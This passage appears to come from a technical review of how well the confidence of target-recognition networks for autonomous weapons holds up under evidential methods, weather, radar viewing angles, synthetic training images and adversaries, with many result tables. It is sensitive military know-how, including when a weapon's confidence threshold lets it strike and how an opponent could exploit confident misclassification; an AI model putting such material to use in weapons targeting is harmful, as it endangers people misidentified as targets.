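| CIFAR-10, 2018 loss | 0.962 | 0.903 | 0.863 | 0.987 |
| CIFAR-10, distilled ensemble | 0.958 | 0.927 | 0.890 | 0.957 |
| CIFAR-10, distilled dropout | 0.891 | 0.879 | 0.839 | 0.903 |
| CIFAR-100, 2018 loss | 0.687 | 0.748 | 0.737 | 0.505 |
| CIFAR-100, distilled ensemble | 0.781 | 0.796 | 0.766 | 0.684 |
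| CIFAR-100, distilled dropout | 0.621 | 0.698 | 0.715 | 0.316 |

With ten classes, the 2018 loss detects damaged images about as well as the distilled ensemble. With a hundred classes, it can't distinguish damaged images from clean ones, and the distilled dropout network tends to give them less uncertainty than clean images. Shen and colleagues also tested selective classification based on total uncertainty, and the distilled ensembles again did better than the standard evidential methods, especially on CIFAR-100.

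Some evidential methods estimate evidence from how densely the training images fill the network's feature space. These methods can fail when the network places unfamiliar images in the same region as familiar ones, as Shen and colleagues found with one such network. Su and colleagues found much the same with new subtypes of familiar objects. Another density-based method had an AUROC between 0.15 and 0.26 on CIFAR-10, so it was usually more certain about unfamiliar images than about familiar ones.

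Plain softmax confidence sometimes does better than the 2018 loss. In *Uncertainty Estimation by Flexible Evidential Deep Learning*, Yoon and Kim (2025) report how well each method separates clean CIFAR-10 images from distorted ones, measured by the area under the precision-recall curve. Random guessing would score about 50 if the two groups are equally large. Softmax scored 75.0 and the 2018 loss 70.2 at the strongest distortion, and softmax also scored higher at the four weaker levels. The evidential network's scores use its aleatoric uncertainty, so they do not test vacuity.

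Another of their tests examined whether evidential networks can separate ignorance from ambiguity, the main advantage claimed for them. They trained networks on handwritten digits, including deliberately ambiguous ones, then showed them pictures of clothing. The standard evidential network's epistemic uncertainty for ambiguous digits overlapped heavily with its epistemic uncertainty for clothing. It scored 92.2 at telling digits from clothing, while softmax scored 98.1. A weapon that relied on such a network to decide whether to look closer or refer the case to the operator would often choose wrongly.

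### When the number of classes differs

Vacuity is K/S, so it also depends on the number of classes, K. In *Rethinking Vacuity for OOD Detection in Evidential Deep Learning*, McNamara (2026) found that this dependence had inflated published results for language models answering multiple-choice questions, where each answer option is a class. An earlier study's code counted four options for the familiar questions and five for some of the unfamiliar ones, although more than 99% of those had only four. The extra class raised the vacuity of the unfamiliar questions and made them look easy to detect.

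McNamara tested a language model trained on the 2018 loss. On one set of unfamiliar science questions, the AUROC was 0.855 when the familiar and unfamiliar questions had different numbers of answer options, but only 0.546, barely above chance, when both had four. The familiar questions were also about science, so the two sets may be too similar to separate. For mathematics questions, which differ more from the training questions, the corrected AUROC was still 0.918. The same mismatch appears in the code of several studies. It affected all the methods within each study, so it doesn't necessarily change how they rank.

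A target recogniser normally has one fixed list of classes, so this error is less likely. But if a developer adds three vehicle types to a three-class network, the same evidence gives a higher vacuity, and any vacuity threshold would have to change too. For example, evidence of 27 for "tank" and none for any other class gives a vacuity of 3/30 = 0.10 with three classes and 6/33 = 0.18 with six.

### Distillation and revised losses

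Shen and colleagues attribute the failures to using a single network, because its training gives no information about how much its predictions would vary if it were trained again. To fix this, they train 100 networks, each on a different random 80% of the training images. They then train one evidential network to output Dirichlet distributions that match the spread of the 100 networks' predictions. The resulting network's epistemic uncertainty does fall as the training set grows. *Ensemble-Based Dirichlet Modeling for Predictive Uncertainty and Selective Classification* (2026) also obtains its Dirichlet parameters from an ensemble instead of from evidential training.

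Distillation suits a weapon well because the developer trains the ensemble beforehand and the weapon carries only one network. Training the ensemble takes a lot of compute, and Shen and colleagues found that detection kept improving as they increased the ensemble from 5 networks to 100, particularly on harder tasks. However, the single network learns to copy the ensemble's disagreement only on the training images, where the members mostly agree. On an unfamiliar vehicle, the members might disagree strongly, but the single network has to extrapolate.

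Three recent methods keep the single network and change its training or output. Pandey and colleagues add a term to the training loss that increases evidence for the correct class when an image yields almost none, so that the network can learn from that image. This addresses the low accuracy on hard datasets more than the meaning of the uncertainty.

Yoon and Kim replace the Dirichlet distribution with a more flexible one that can have several peaks. If a vehicle could be a tank or a truck, this distribution can put one peak near "tank" and another near "truck", whereas an ordinary Dirichlet with equal evidence for both would have a single peak halfway between them. On the strongest distortions of CIFAR-10, their method scored 78.7, ahead of softmax. Its epistemic uncertainty also fell steadily as the training set grew from 500 to 50,000 images. These results are experimental evidence rather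 than a proof, and Yoon and Kim acknowledge that their method doesn't fully separate the two kinds of uncertainty and still needs an added term to control the epistemic part.

Tang and colleagues extend the penalty to the evidence for all classes, including the right one, and report better detection of unfamiliar images than earlier evidential methods. The extended penalty stops the evidence from growing without limit, but it also gives their loss the form that Shen and colleagues analysed, so the ideal amount of evidence again depends on a number the developer chooses. They also add a final layer that caps the evidence for each class, which limits confidence too. With three classes and at most 16 units of evidence per class, confidence can't exceed 17/19, or about 0.89, so a weapon that abstains below 0.9 would never act.

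## Weather, terrain and sensor settings: measured effects on calibration

Most experiments so far used photographs of everyday objects, which differ from the output of a military sensor. Lehmann and colleagues used images more like that output, testing satellite and aerial images under simulated cloud, sensor noise and motion blur. Other researchers have tested road cameras in bad weather and radar at new viewing angles, but many measured only accuracy.

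### Cloud, noise and blur in overhead images

Lehmann and colleagues used 16 ready-made encoders, the parts of a network that turn an image into a list of numbers called features. They kept each encoder's weights fixed and trained only a simple classifier on its features, which is the usual way to deploy such models. Eight encoders had learned from satellite or aerial images, seven had learned from ordinary photographs, and one used random filters. The classifiers sorted images from four datasets, each with 10 to 45 kinds of scene.

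The simulated cloud covered about 20% of the pixels at severity 1 and all of them at severity 5. The table gives averages over the four datasets.

| Condition | Accuracy, all 16 encoders | ECE, satellite-trained | ECE, photograph-trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.84 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Cloud, severity 3 | 0.34 | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| Cloud, severity 5 | 0.15 | 0.56 | 0.39 |
| Noise, severity 3 | 0.15 | 0.69 | 0.43 |
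| Noise, severity 5 | 0.08 | 0.74 | 0.55 |
| Blur, severity 3 | 0.66 | 0.17 | 0.07 |
| Blur, severity 5 | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.19 |

Lehmann and colleagues also calculated a signed error, average confidence minus accuracy. It was positive for almost every encoder and grew with severity, so nearly all the ECE under corruption comes from overconfidence. Adding the ECE to the accuracy therefore gives a rough estimate of average confidence. For the 16 encoders together, this estimate fell only from 0.69 to 0.65 between cloud severities 3 and 5, while accuracy fell from 0.34 to 0.15. Under the heaviest noise, the classifiers were barely more accurate than random guessing, but their average confidence was about 0.75.

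The lightest cloud tripled the average ECE. Calibration therefore worsened well before full cloud cover, which may leave too little in the image for any classifier to be accurate.

Clean tests were also a poor guide to which encoder would be best calibrated under cloud. Lehmann and colleagues compared rankings with Kendall's τ:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

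The ranking of the 16 encoders by ECE on clean data had little relation to their ranking at cloud severity 3 (Kendall's τ = 0.07). About 64 of the 120 encoder pairs kept their order, compared with 60 expected by chance. The accuracy ranking changed less under cloud (τ = 0.39), but τ was only 0.05 under noise of the same severity. Each τ is imprecise with only 16 encoders, but the rankings under all three corruptions agreed less with the clean rankings. The ECE rankings at cloud severities 3 and 5 were similar (τ = 0.72), so a test under moderate cloud is a much better guide to the ranking under heavy cloud than a clean test is.

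Among the encoders tested, Swin-Tiny had the highest expected calibration error (ECE) on clean images (0.064) but the lowest at cloud severity 3 (0.09). A developer choosing an encoder by its calibration on clean images would therefore have rejected the one that was best calibrated at that cloud severity.

Lehmann and colleagues repeated the noise and blur tests on five segmentation datasets, in which a network labels every pixel. At the highest severity, blur multiplied the ECE of satellite-trained encoders by 4.8 on average, and noise by 8.3. For photograph-trained encoders, the factors were 3.5 and 7.3.

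### Why the satellite-trained encoders did worse

On clean satellite images, encoders with and without satellite training were about equally accurate and equally well calibrated. On corrupted images, the satellite-trained encoders had the higher average expected calibration error (ECE) in all 15 combinations of corruption and severity.

Lehmann and colleagues looked for an explanation in the features. They measured how much corruption rearranges them with centred kernel alignment, or CKA:

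CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖)

X and Y hold the features of the clean and corrupted images, respectively, with one row per image and each column's mean subtracted. The bars denote the square root of the sum of the squared entries. A CKA of 1 means that the images keep the same arrangement relative to one another after corruption. CKA averaged 0.82 for the satellite-trained encoders and 0.61 for the others, so corruption changed this arrangement less in the satellite-trained encoders.

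Confidence can stay high because features barely change, and two other measurements fit this explanation. Among photograph-trained encoders, confidence fell slightly as features moved further from their clean position (rank correlation −0.17), while among satellite-trained encoders it hardly fell at all (−0.07). Lehmann and colleagues also counted images whose features had moved more than the median distance but which still got a wrong answer with confidence above 0.9. A weapon with a confidence threshold of 0.9 would act on all of these images, which made up 14% of the images for satellite-trained encoders and 6% for the others.

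These findings are correlational. Rigidity went with a larger rise in ECE in all 15 conditions, but only six of the correlations were statistically significant, and the 15 results are not independent because every condition uses the same encoders. One satellite-trained encoder, Panopticon, had rigid features yet produced the fewest of these confident errors. The satellite and photograph encoders also differ in size, design and training method. Photograph encoders are often trained on deliberately blurred and recoloured images, which could by itself make them better at handling blur. Showing that rigidity causes overconfidence would require training encoders that differ only in their training images.

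### Attempts to repair the confidence

Temperature scaling, fitted on 400 clean images, barely changed the average ECE under cloud at severity 3. The average went from 0.400 to 0.403 for satellite-trained encoders and from 0.241 to 0.251 for photograph-trained ones. Some individual encoders changed much more, in both directions. Prithvi's ECE fell from 0.59 to 0.52, while Swin-Tiny's rose from 0.09 to 0.16. Swin-Tiny's classifier was probably underconfident on clean images, which kept its ECE low under cloud until temperature scaling raised its confidence.

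Ensembles helped somewhat. For one encoder they lowered the ECE at cloud severity 5 by 0.18, but for Prithvi they raised it by 0.03. Each ensemble consisted of five classifiers on top of the same frozen encoder. If cloud leaves the features almost unchanged, all five classifiers get nearly the same input, so their predictions are likely to be similar. The result is therefore weak evidence about ensembles of separately trained networks, which generally did better in the experiments on photographs.

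The most effective fix was to replace the simple classifier with a Gaussian process. This roughly halved overconfidence under heavy cloud at similar accuracy, but tripled the ECE on clean images, from about 0.036 to 0.108. The Gaussian process was also harder to train, and the first version gave unstable results for several encoders. Whether the change is worthwhile for a weapon depends on whether the model is overconfident or underconfident on clean images, since underconfidence is safer.

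### Dropping the least confident answers

Lehmann and colleagues tested whether confidence still ranked the answers correctly by discarding the 10% with the lowest confidence and measuring how much accuracy improved. The gain shrank to zero as severity rose, and for a few encoders it became slightly negative.

Part of this decline follows arithmetically from the lower accuracy. Discarding 10% of the answers can raise an accuracy of 0.84 by at most 0.09 and an accuracy of 0.15 by at most 0.02. Both limits assume a perfect ranking, in which every discarded answer is wrong.

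Their second measure is more informative. It is the area under the curve of selective risk against coverage, minus the area for a perfect ranking, so 0 is ideal. A random ranking would score −(1 − r) ln(1 − r), where r is the error rate.

| Condition | Measured score | Random ranking, approximately |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.038 | 0.15 |
| Cloud, severity 3 | 0.187 | 0.37 |
| Cloud, severity 5 | 0.201 | 0.28 |

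Confidence therefore still helped somewhat to identify wrong answers, but much less than on clean images. Under heavy cloud, a weapon that abstained on its least confident answers would avoid few of its errors unless it abstained almost always.

Lehmann and colleagues suggest basing abstention on the features instead, such as how far an image's features are from those of the training images. That might work for cloud, but it would probably work less well for a new type of tank, whose features may be close to those of familiar tanks.

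### Road scenes in rain, fog and snow

Bad weather doesn't always ruin calibration. Diet, Kassem Sbeyti and Karg (2024), in *Prediction Accuracy & Reliability*, trained networks on single objects cropped from American road scenes, in seven classes such as car, truck and pedestrian. They tested them on real winter driving in Canada, on German streets filmed with a different camera setup, and on images with simulated rain or fog. They also collected unusual examples of known classes, such as concrete mixers and seated people. These are the results for ConvNeXt-Tiny, the most robust of their three networks:

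| Test images | Accuracy, one network | ECE, one network | ECE, ensemble of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same source as training | 0.948 | 0.011 | 0.011 |
| German streets | 0.965 | 0.020 | 0.008 |
| Real snow and rain | 0.928 | 0.010 | 0.008 |
| Simulated light fog | 0.912 | 0.017 | 0.015 |
| Simulated heavy fog | 0.830 | 0.033 | 0.024 |
| Simulated light rain | 0.850 | 0.019 | 0.018 |
| Simulated heavy rain | 0.729 | 0.032 | 0.013 |
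| Unusual examples | 0.895 | 0.057 | 0.044 |

Heavy rain lowered the single network's accuracy by 22 points, but its ECE stayed near 0.03, so its confidence must have fallen almost as much as its accuracy. In the satellite tests, accuracy was 0.66 and ECE averaged about 0.13 at blur severity 3.

Several differences could explain the milder result. Diet and colleagues trained with artificially altered images, and about 1,900 of their 25,000 training images already showed rain. A similar number showed snow, but only 36 showed fog. They also left out objects less than 30 pixels wide and many partly hidden ones, which a target recogniser would have to handle. Still, the result suggests that a network can stay fairly well calibrated in bad weather if its training data includes bad weather.

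The unusual examples gave the highest ECE, although they cost only five points of accuracy, which fits Su and colleagues' results on new subtypes.

### Object detectors and lidar

An object detector's calibration depends heavily on its design. *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (2026) compares several designs on road scenes in clear weather, rain, fog and snow, and at night. YOLO detectors, which find and classify objects in one step, kept a low ECE throughout. The ECE of Faster R-CNN, which first proposes regions and then classifies them, rose from 0.20 in clear weather to 0.28 in rain. Another detector's confidence scores were badly wrong even in clear weather, with an ECE of 0.44 that rose to 0.58 at night, but ECE alone doesn't show whether the scores were too high or too low.

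Calibration measured on the objects a detector reports does not account for the objects it misses. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) reviews a test of a detector on road scenes from a different dataset, in which most of the errors were missed objects. In another study it reviews, researchers corrected a detector's scores with isotonic regression, which fits a rising step function from confidence to accuracy. The correction improved calibration in simulated fog, but the detector still located objects less precisely than in clear air.

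*Query2Uncertainty* (2026) tests corrections for a detector that estimates objects' positions in three dimensions. In simulated fog, the detector's calibration error averaged more than 6 percentage points with every correction.

Snow and fog scatter the laser pulses that lidar uses to measure distance, but published calibration figures for lidar in these conditions are hard to find. In *Can We Trust You?*, Feng, Rosenbaum and colleagues (2019) found that a lidar detector's uncertainties were miscalibrated for both object class and position, and that recalibration reduced the miscalibration considerably.

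### What simulated weather leaves out

Most of these results come from filters applied to clear images. A rain filter adds streaks but does not make the vehicle look wet, change reflections from the road or leave drops on the lens, as real rain does. Real snow can also cover the edges a network uses to recognise a tank. Drivers and soldiers behave differently in bad weather, so the mix of vehicles may change as well as the images.

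The strength of a filter is also somewhat arbitrary. Diet and colleagues noticed that their rain and fog filters affected dark images more than bright ones. Lehmann and colleagues adjusted the cloud and noise to each dataset's sensor, so severity 3 doesn't correspond to the same physical condition across datasets. Diet and colleagues cite earlier research that found little or no correlation between networks' performance under synthetic and natural shifts. A recogniser that passes a test with simulated fog may therefore fail in real fog, and the ranking of two recognisers could reverse between the two.

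### Radar from a different angle

Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) builds an image from radar echoes collected along a flight path. It works at night and through cloud, which makes it attractive for target recognition, but the image depends strongly on viewing geometry. A tank's brightest echoes come from its corners and flat plates, and a steeper downward viewing angle changes which ones reflect most strongly.

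MSTAR, the standard public dataset for this task, contains radar images of military ground vehicles. In the usual test, the recogniser trains on images taken at a depression angle (the angle below the horizontal) of 17° and is tested on images taken at 15°. Larger changes, called extended operating conditions, include steeper angles, different versions of the same vehicle, partial obstruction, added noise and changes in resolution.

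Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf (2020), in *Automatic Target Recognition on Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery*, compared published methods trained on three vehicles at 17°. Average accuracy was about 98% at 30° and 76% at 45°. At 45°, the best method reached 92% and the worst 36%, barely above the 33% expected from guessing. Most of these methods matched each image to a combination of training images instead of using a neural network, and the survey compares only accuracy. A recogniser whose average confidence stayed at 98% at 45° while its accuracy fell to 76% would be overconfident by 22 percentage points.

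Lee and Kim (2025), in *Semantic-Aware Gaussian Process Calibration with Structured Layerwise Kernels for Deep Neural Networks*, measured calibration on MSTAR under a milder shift. They describe training on images at 15° and testing on a mixture of images at 17° and 30°, and report one ECE for the whole mixture.

| Network | ECE | ECE after temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Standard convolutional network | 0.011 | 0.021 |
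| ResNet-18 | 0.034 | 0.034 |
| AConvNet | 0.183 | 0.169 |

The angle alone can't explain AConvNet's high ECE. Its test accuracy dropped from 93% to 76% in the last round of training, while its accuracy on the training and validation images stayed nearly perfect, so a developer without labelled test images would not have noticed the drop.

Temperature scaling made the standard network's calibration worse because the network had classified every validation image correctly. With no errors to penalise, the log loss keeps falling as the temperature shrinks. The search stopped at T = 0.03, which multiplies every logit by about 32. With two classes, a logit lead of 0.1 then gives a confidence of 0.96, compared with 0.52 before scaling. Calibrating a radar recogniser therefore requires images difficult enough to produce some mistakes.

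Radar images also contain speckle, a grainy pattern caused by interfering echoes. *Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Learning-Based Segmentation of Roads in Synthetic Aperture Radar* (2021) describes networks trained to map roads from images with the speckle filtered out. The researchers tested them on a mixture of filtered images and copies with speckle added back, removed the most uncertain images as if for human review, and scored the networks on the rest. An ensemble of five networks did best. Monte Carlo dropout did worse than a single ordinary network, even though it removed more of the speckled images than the ensemble did. The ensemble was better at identifying the images it had mapped badly, which is more useful to a reviewer than identifying unfamiliar ones.

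The same experiment exposed a problem with averaging uncertainty over a whole image. Roads fill only a small part of each image, so confident predictions about the background outweighed uncertain ones about roads. Uncertainty became useful only when the researchers measured it over pixels that might be road. A small vehicle in a large scene would cause the same problem.

### New terrain and new regions

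Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf report that MSTAR's training and test images have such similar backgrounds that recognisers can score highly even when the target is missing from the image. A network that relies on the background could be accurate and well calibrated on MSTAR, then become inaccurate and poorly calibrated when the same vehicles are on different ground.

Evidence about new regions consists mostly of accuracy figures. EarthShift, a benchmark that Lehmann and colleagues discuss, tests eight satellite-image models on places, sensors and periods held out of training. Performance fell by roughly 15% to 20%, and training on satellite images gave no advantage over training on photographs. EarthShift does not measure calibration. Lehmann and colleagues checked 152 papers presenting foundation models for satellite imagery and found that none reported ECE, Brier score or any other calibration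 measure.

The German street images in Diet and colleagues' study combine a new country with a new camera, and the network's ECE rose only from 0.011 to 0.020. But the test covered only cars and pedestrians, which look much the same in Karlsruhe as in San Francisco. Moving from desert to forest would change the background far more and could also hide part of each vehicle.

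## Classifiers trained on synthetic sensor images

A developer who wants a network to recognise a foreign tank may have no real radar images of it. *Soft Segmented Randomization* (Kim, Jang and colleagues, 2024) describes collecting such images as nearly impossible. Even when a developer can borrow a vehicle, flying a radar past it at many angles is expensive. The image also changes with the turret's position, the equipment on the hull and the ground underneath, and no flight programme could cover every combination. Developers therefore often train on synthetic images, which a computer calculates from a 3D model.

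### How a simulator makes a radar image

Camus, Monteux and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Generation of Representative Synthetic Dataset with Salsa to Train ATR Models*, use a simulator that works roughly like this:

1. The developer takes a 3D model of the vehicle, in this case from the internet, and assigns a material to each surface.
2. The simulator places the model on artificial ground and sends rays towards it from the radar's position.
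3. It follows each ray as it bounces between the vehicle and the ground, and calculates the echo from the last surface the ray hits.
4. It adds up the echoes on a grid, which gives an ideal image without noise.
5. It blurs this image to the resolution of the real radar and adds sensor noise.

Camus and colleagues simulated 21,600 radar images of ten vehicles in about seven minutes on one graphics card. Their simulator saves time by calculating the echoes for a single antenna position, so it leaves out effects that build up as a real radar moves along its flight path.

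The way the ground is simulated affects accuracy on real images. Networks trained on images without echoes between vehicle and ground correctly classified 77.9% of measured MSTAR images. Simulating flat ground raised this to 79.4%, and the best of nine rough surfaces raised it to 86.4%. A developer who doesn't know where the target will be can't choose the right surface in advance, but training on all nine together worked about as well as training on the best one.

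### The SAMPLE dataset

In 2019 the US Air Force Research Laboratory released SAMPLE, a dataset for studying the differences between synthetic and measured radar images. It has 1,345 pairs of images of ten military vehicles, and the synthetic image in each pair matches the vehicle, viewing angle and radar settings of the measured one. The developers' overview, *The Synthetic and Measured Paired and Labeled Experiment (SAMPLE) Dataset*, explains that they used photographs from the original radar flights to position hatches and equipment correctly on the 3D models. The radar's wavelength is about 3 cm, so even a small hatch can change the echo.

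Synthetic images still differ from measured ones. The simulated ground is flat and empty, while real ground has slopes, rocks and plants. The 3D models have no dents or dirt. Kim and colleagues also found that the background echoes, or clutter, had weaker speckle in the synthetic images.

Because of these differences, a ResNet-18 that Kim and colleagues trained only on SAMPLE's synthetic images classified 52% of the measured test images correctly. When they randomly varied the clutter and added noise during training, accuracy rose to 95%. Much of the original error therefore came from the network's reliance on background and noise details that the simulator reproduces inaccurately.

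An advantage of simulation is that the developer controls the background, which recognisers can exploit in measured MSTAR images. In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Shaya (2026) trained a network on only the outer 16 pixels of each image, and it identified the vehicle correctly 73% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing.

### When the vehicle differs from the 3D model

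SAMPLE's 3D models match the vehicles in the test images unusually well, which a developer working from a few photographs of a foreign tank couldn't achieve. In *Robust SAR ATR on MSTAR with Deep Learning Models*, Camus, Le Barbu and Monteux (2022) tested the effect of a worse match. They started from training methods with which Inkawhich, Inkawhich and colleagues (2021) had reached 91% on SAMPLE, and added other variants of the T-72 tank and the BMP-2 infantry fighting vehicle to the test images. They also undid SAMPLE's alignment of each measured image with its synthetic counterpart, because aligning them requires knowing which vehicle the measured image shows.

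A second test used new training images made with MOCEM, a simulator developed for the French defence ministry, from 3D models found on the internet. The models had many small errors. The T-72's turret pointed the wrong way, the ZIL-131 truck was 15 cm too wide and had no front winch, and a log on the back of an anti-aircraft gun had the reflectivity of metal.

| Training images | Measured test images | Best accuracy | Best accuracy with random shifts in training |
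|---|---|---|---|
| SAMPLE | SAMPLE, original | 91% | not reported |
| SAMPLE | SAMPLE, not lined up, with extra variants | 49% | 66% |
| MOCEM | MSTAR | 27% | 54% |
| MOCEM, with the 2022 paper's own method | MSTAR | not reported | 75% |

The "random shifts" column shows that part of the loss came from the vehicle's position in the image. The paper's method also varied the resolution, clutter and noise, altered the training images to make them harder to classify, and averaged ten networks.

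In a separate experiment, Camus and colleagues isolated the effect of the variants. They trained networks on measured images of only one variant of each of the two vehicles, then tested them on all the variants. For the T-72, accuracy was 93% on the variant in the training set and 72% on the others. For the BMP-2, it fell from 80% to 68%. The experiment covers only two vehicles, but it shows that a change of equipment can cause many errors even when all the images are measured. If confidence falls as little as it did on Su and colleagues' new subtypes, the networks would make many of these errors with high confidence.

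Classifiers trained on images from the newer simulator, which again used 3D models from the internet, reached 87% accuracy on MSTAR in 2026. The test images still came from one radar and, as far as Camus and colleagues know, one field.

### Calibration on synthetic images

A developer without measured radar images has to fit a temperature or a conformal threshold on synthetic ones, and the resulting correction may not work on real images.

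In their 2026 experiments, Camus and colleagues also tested their networks on synthetic images with new ground surfaces, which they had altered to imitate the gap between simulation and reality. Accuracy averaged 93.6% on these images, compared with 87% on measured ones. If a developer had calibrated the recogniser perfectly on those synthetic images, and its average confidence stayed the same on measured ones, that confidence would imply about 6 mistakes per 100 vehicles, but the recogniser would make 13.

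The difference can be far larger. In the first MOCEM test of 2022, training converged well with every method, yet accuracy on measured images was between 20% and 27%. Camus and colleagues point out that a developer could not have detected this problem during training. If the network also classifies every synthetic validation image correctly, temperature scaling will raise its confidence further, as it did in Lee and Kim's radar experiment.

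Measured validation images can mislead in the same way if they come from the same landscapes as the training images. Shaya trained a network on radar images of 40 civilian vehicle types in two simple landscapes. The network correctly classified 96.8% of held-out images from those landscapes, but 22.8% of images from new ones, such as a factory site and a city.

Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues (2025), in *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data*, a study by US Navy and Air Force researchers, used SAMPLE to test whether a detector could flag measured images as unfamiliar to networks trained on synthetic ones. The researchers trained the networks on synthetic images with heavy added noise and flagged any image whose features were too far from those of the training images. For four networks, the detector flagged 48% to 92% of the synthetic images without added noise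 but only 16% to 32% of the measured images, even though accuracy was lower on the measured images. The detector responded more to the missing noise than to the differences that caused errors, and Rainey and colleagues conclude that such a detector can't replace measuring performance.

Their training also depended on measured data, because they chose the strength of the noise by testing on measured images. This choice raised accuracy from at most 26% to between 73% and 92%. A developer with only synthetic images would have had to guess the noise strength.

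### Adding a little measured data

Adding even a few hundred measured images to a synthetic training set helps a great deal. In *The Comparability of Model Fusion to Measured Data in Confuser Rejection*, Flynn, Ebersole and Zelnio (2025) trained networks on synthetic images of ten target vehicles, with and without 250 measured images. They also tested whether the networks could distinguish the targets from vehicles that were not in the training set.

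| Measured training images | Networks | Accuracy on targets | AUROC, targets against unfamiliar vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 43% | 0.823 |
| 0 | 25, averaged | 35% | 0.797 |
| 250 | 1 | 86% | 0.912 |
| 250 | 25, averaged | 92% | 0.952 |

Without measured images, the ensemble did worse than a single network, probably because averaging reinforced the mistakes its members shared. An ensemble is therefore useful alongside measured data but is a poor substitute for it. The best ensemble in the table was right only 74% of the time when it also had to reject unfamiliar vehicles.

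The measured images may also be of the wrong vehicles, since a developer can probably get them for its own side's trucks and tanks but not for an opponent's. It might fill the gaps with synthetic images, but another of Shaya's experiments suggests a danger in this. He trained networks on images of 40 vehicle types from one angle, and added images from a second angle for only 30 of them. When the angles were 45° apart, the networks correctly identified the other ten types in 9% of images from the second angle, and labeled 90% of those images as one of the 30 types. Networks trained without second-angle images of any type identified the ten correctly in 22%.

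The networks seem to have learned that an image from the second angle must show one of the 30 types. Similarly, a network trained on measured images of some vehicles and synthetic images of others might learn that any real-looking image shows a vehicle from the first group. Shaya calls the wrong answers confident, but he counted labels and did not measure confidence.

Almost all published work on this gap for military targets measures accuracy or the rejection of unfamiliar vehicles, and very little measures whether the classifier's confidence is right. *Calibrated confidences and prediction sets for open set SAR ATR* (Chakravarthy, Ashby and Zelnio, 2024) is an exception. It calibrates radar classifiers using only a small amount of measured data for training and calibration, both when every vehicle belongs to a known class and when some do not. It then uses the calibrated confidences to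 build sets of classes that contain the true target, with an error rate the user chooses.

If those sets rely on the usual conformal guarantee, the amount of measured data limits what can be guaranteed. With fewer than 99 calibration images, sets guaranteed to miss the true class at most 1% of the time must include every class. With 50 images and a 90% target, the coverage obtained from a particular calibration sample is typically within about four percentage points of the target, even if conditions don't change. If none of the measured images show the foreign tank, there is no coverage guarantee for that tank specifically.

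### From a simulated disaster site to a real one

More detailed calibration figures come from civilian robotics. *Assessing Calibration and Conformal Coverage of SAR Perception Models under Sim-to-Real Shift* (Argüello Ron, Cruz Ulloa and colleagues, August 2026) tested two models that a search-and-rescue (SAR) robot uses to recognise terrain. The 1,240 colour images show a disaster training site, some as computer renderings and others as photographs of a physical copy. The test sets contain 52 simulated and 72 real images.

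The first model, a brain-inspired network called BCPNN, classifies small square patches of images as ground, grass, gravel or wood. Its accuracy fell from 60.4% on simulated images to 58.1% on real ones, and its ECE rose from 0.385 to 0.403. Argüello Ron and colleagues checked whether this rise could be due to chance by recalculating it on 10,000 random resamples of the test data. When they resampled individual patches, the 95% interval for the rise was 0.005 to 0.032. But patches from the same image resemble each other, so they aren't independent. Resampling whole images widened the interval to −0.022 to 0.059, which includes zero. The model was badly overconfident on both simulated and real images, but these results don't establish that it was worse on real ones.

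The second model, YOLOv8m-seg, outlines objects and surfaces. Its ECE appeared to improve from 0.448 to 0.035, and its accuracy rose from 54.0% to 98.5%, but both scores leave out the pixels it did not label. It labelled only 1% of the pixels in real images, compared with 6% in simulated ones, even with a confidence threshold of 0.001. A target recogniser could similarly get an excellent ECE by classifying a few easy vehicles and missing the rest.

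Argüello Ron and colleagues then fitted three corrections on simulated images and applied them unchanged to the real images. Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve for each class that maps scores to probabilities. The table gives the ECE.

| Correction | BCPNN, simulated | BCPNN, real | YOLO, simulated | YOLO, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.385 | 0.403 | 0.448 | 0.035 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.055 | 0.067 | 0.201 | 0.642 |
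| Platt scaling | 0.046 | 0.073 | 0.301 | 0.245 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.044 | 0.071 | 0.301 | 0.248 |

Isotonic regression cut BCPNN's ECE on real images by 82%, and temperature scaling did about as well. Both corrections worked because BCPNN was overconfident by nearly the same amount on simulated and real images. For YOLO, temperature scaling made the ECE on real images 18 times higher. The fitted temperature was 19 because YOLO made many overconfident mistakes in simulation. On the real pixels that YOLO labelled, this correction lowered the average confidence from near 1 to roughly 0.34, although 98.5% of the labels were right, so a weapon using it would hardly ever act. The problem did not show in the results on simulated images, where temperature scaling had the lowest ECE of the three. Argüello Ron and colleagues advise checking any correction on held-out real images before deployment.

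Conformal prediction failed for a different reason. Standard conformal sets for BCPNN contained all five classes (the four terrains and a background class) for every patch, real or simulated. The score used here adds the class probabilities from highest to lowest until it reaches the true class. BCPNN gives almost all the probability to one class, so the total was practically 1 for 87% of the calibration patches. This raised the threshold to 1 as well, so every class was included. Weighting the simulated patches by their resemblance to real ones did not change the result.

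Softening the probabilities with a temperature before forming the prediction sets made the sets smaller, but they still included about four of the five classes on average. With a target of 90%, they contained the true class for 86% of simulated patches and 93% of real ones. Gibbs and Candès's method, which requires the true class after each prediction, came closest to the target on real images. Its sets contained the true class 90.7% of the time and included 3.5 classes on average.

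## Opponents who change their behaviour

An opponent can watch which vehicles a weapon attacks and which it passes by, learn what makes the weapon's network wrong and confident, and do more of it. Fog also lowers the network's accuracy, but it isn't chosen to produce confident errors.

Suppose there are 1,000 ways to paint, load and park a military truck, and ten of them make the weapon classify it as civilian with high confidence. An opponent who knows nothing about the weapon will use one of the ten about 1% of the time, and a test on randomly chosen trucks would measure that error rate. Once the opponent discovers one of the ten, they can use it on every truck, which raises the error rate to 100% without any change in the network.

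In *Beyond Perturbations* (2020), Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues compared the two situations using handwritten letters. They trained SelectiveNet, a network that learns when to abstain as well as what to answer, on eight lowercase letters. One test set added capitals, a natural kind of change. For another, they found one misclassified example of each letter and added 3,000 barely altered copies of it.

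| Test set | Abstained | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Lowercase letters | 21.1% | 0.02% |
| Half lowercase, half capitals | 45.9% | 0.81% |
| Half lowercase, half copied mistakes | 24.0% | 76.8% |

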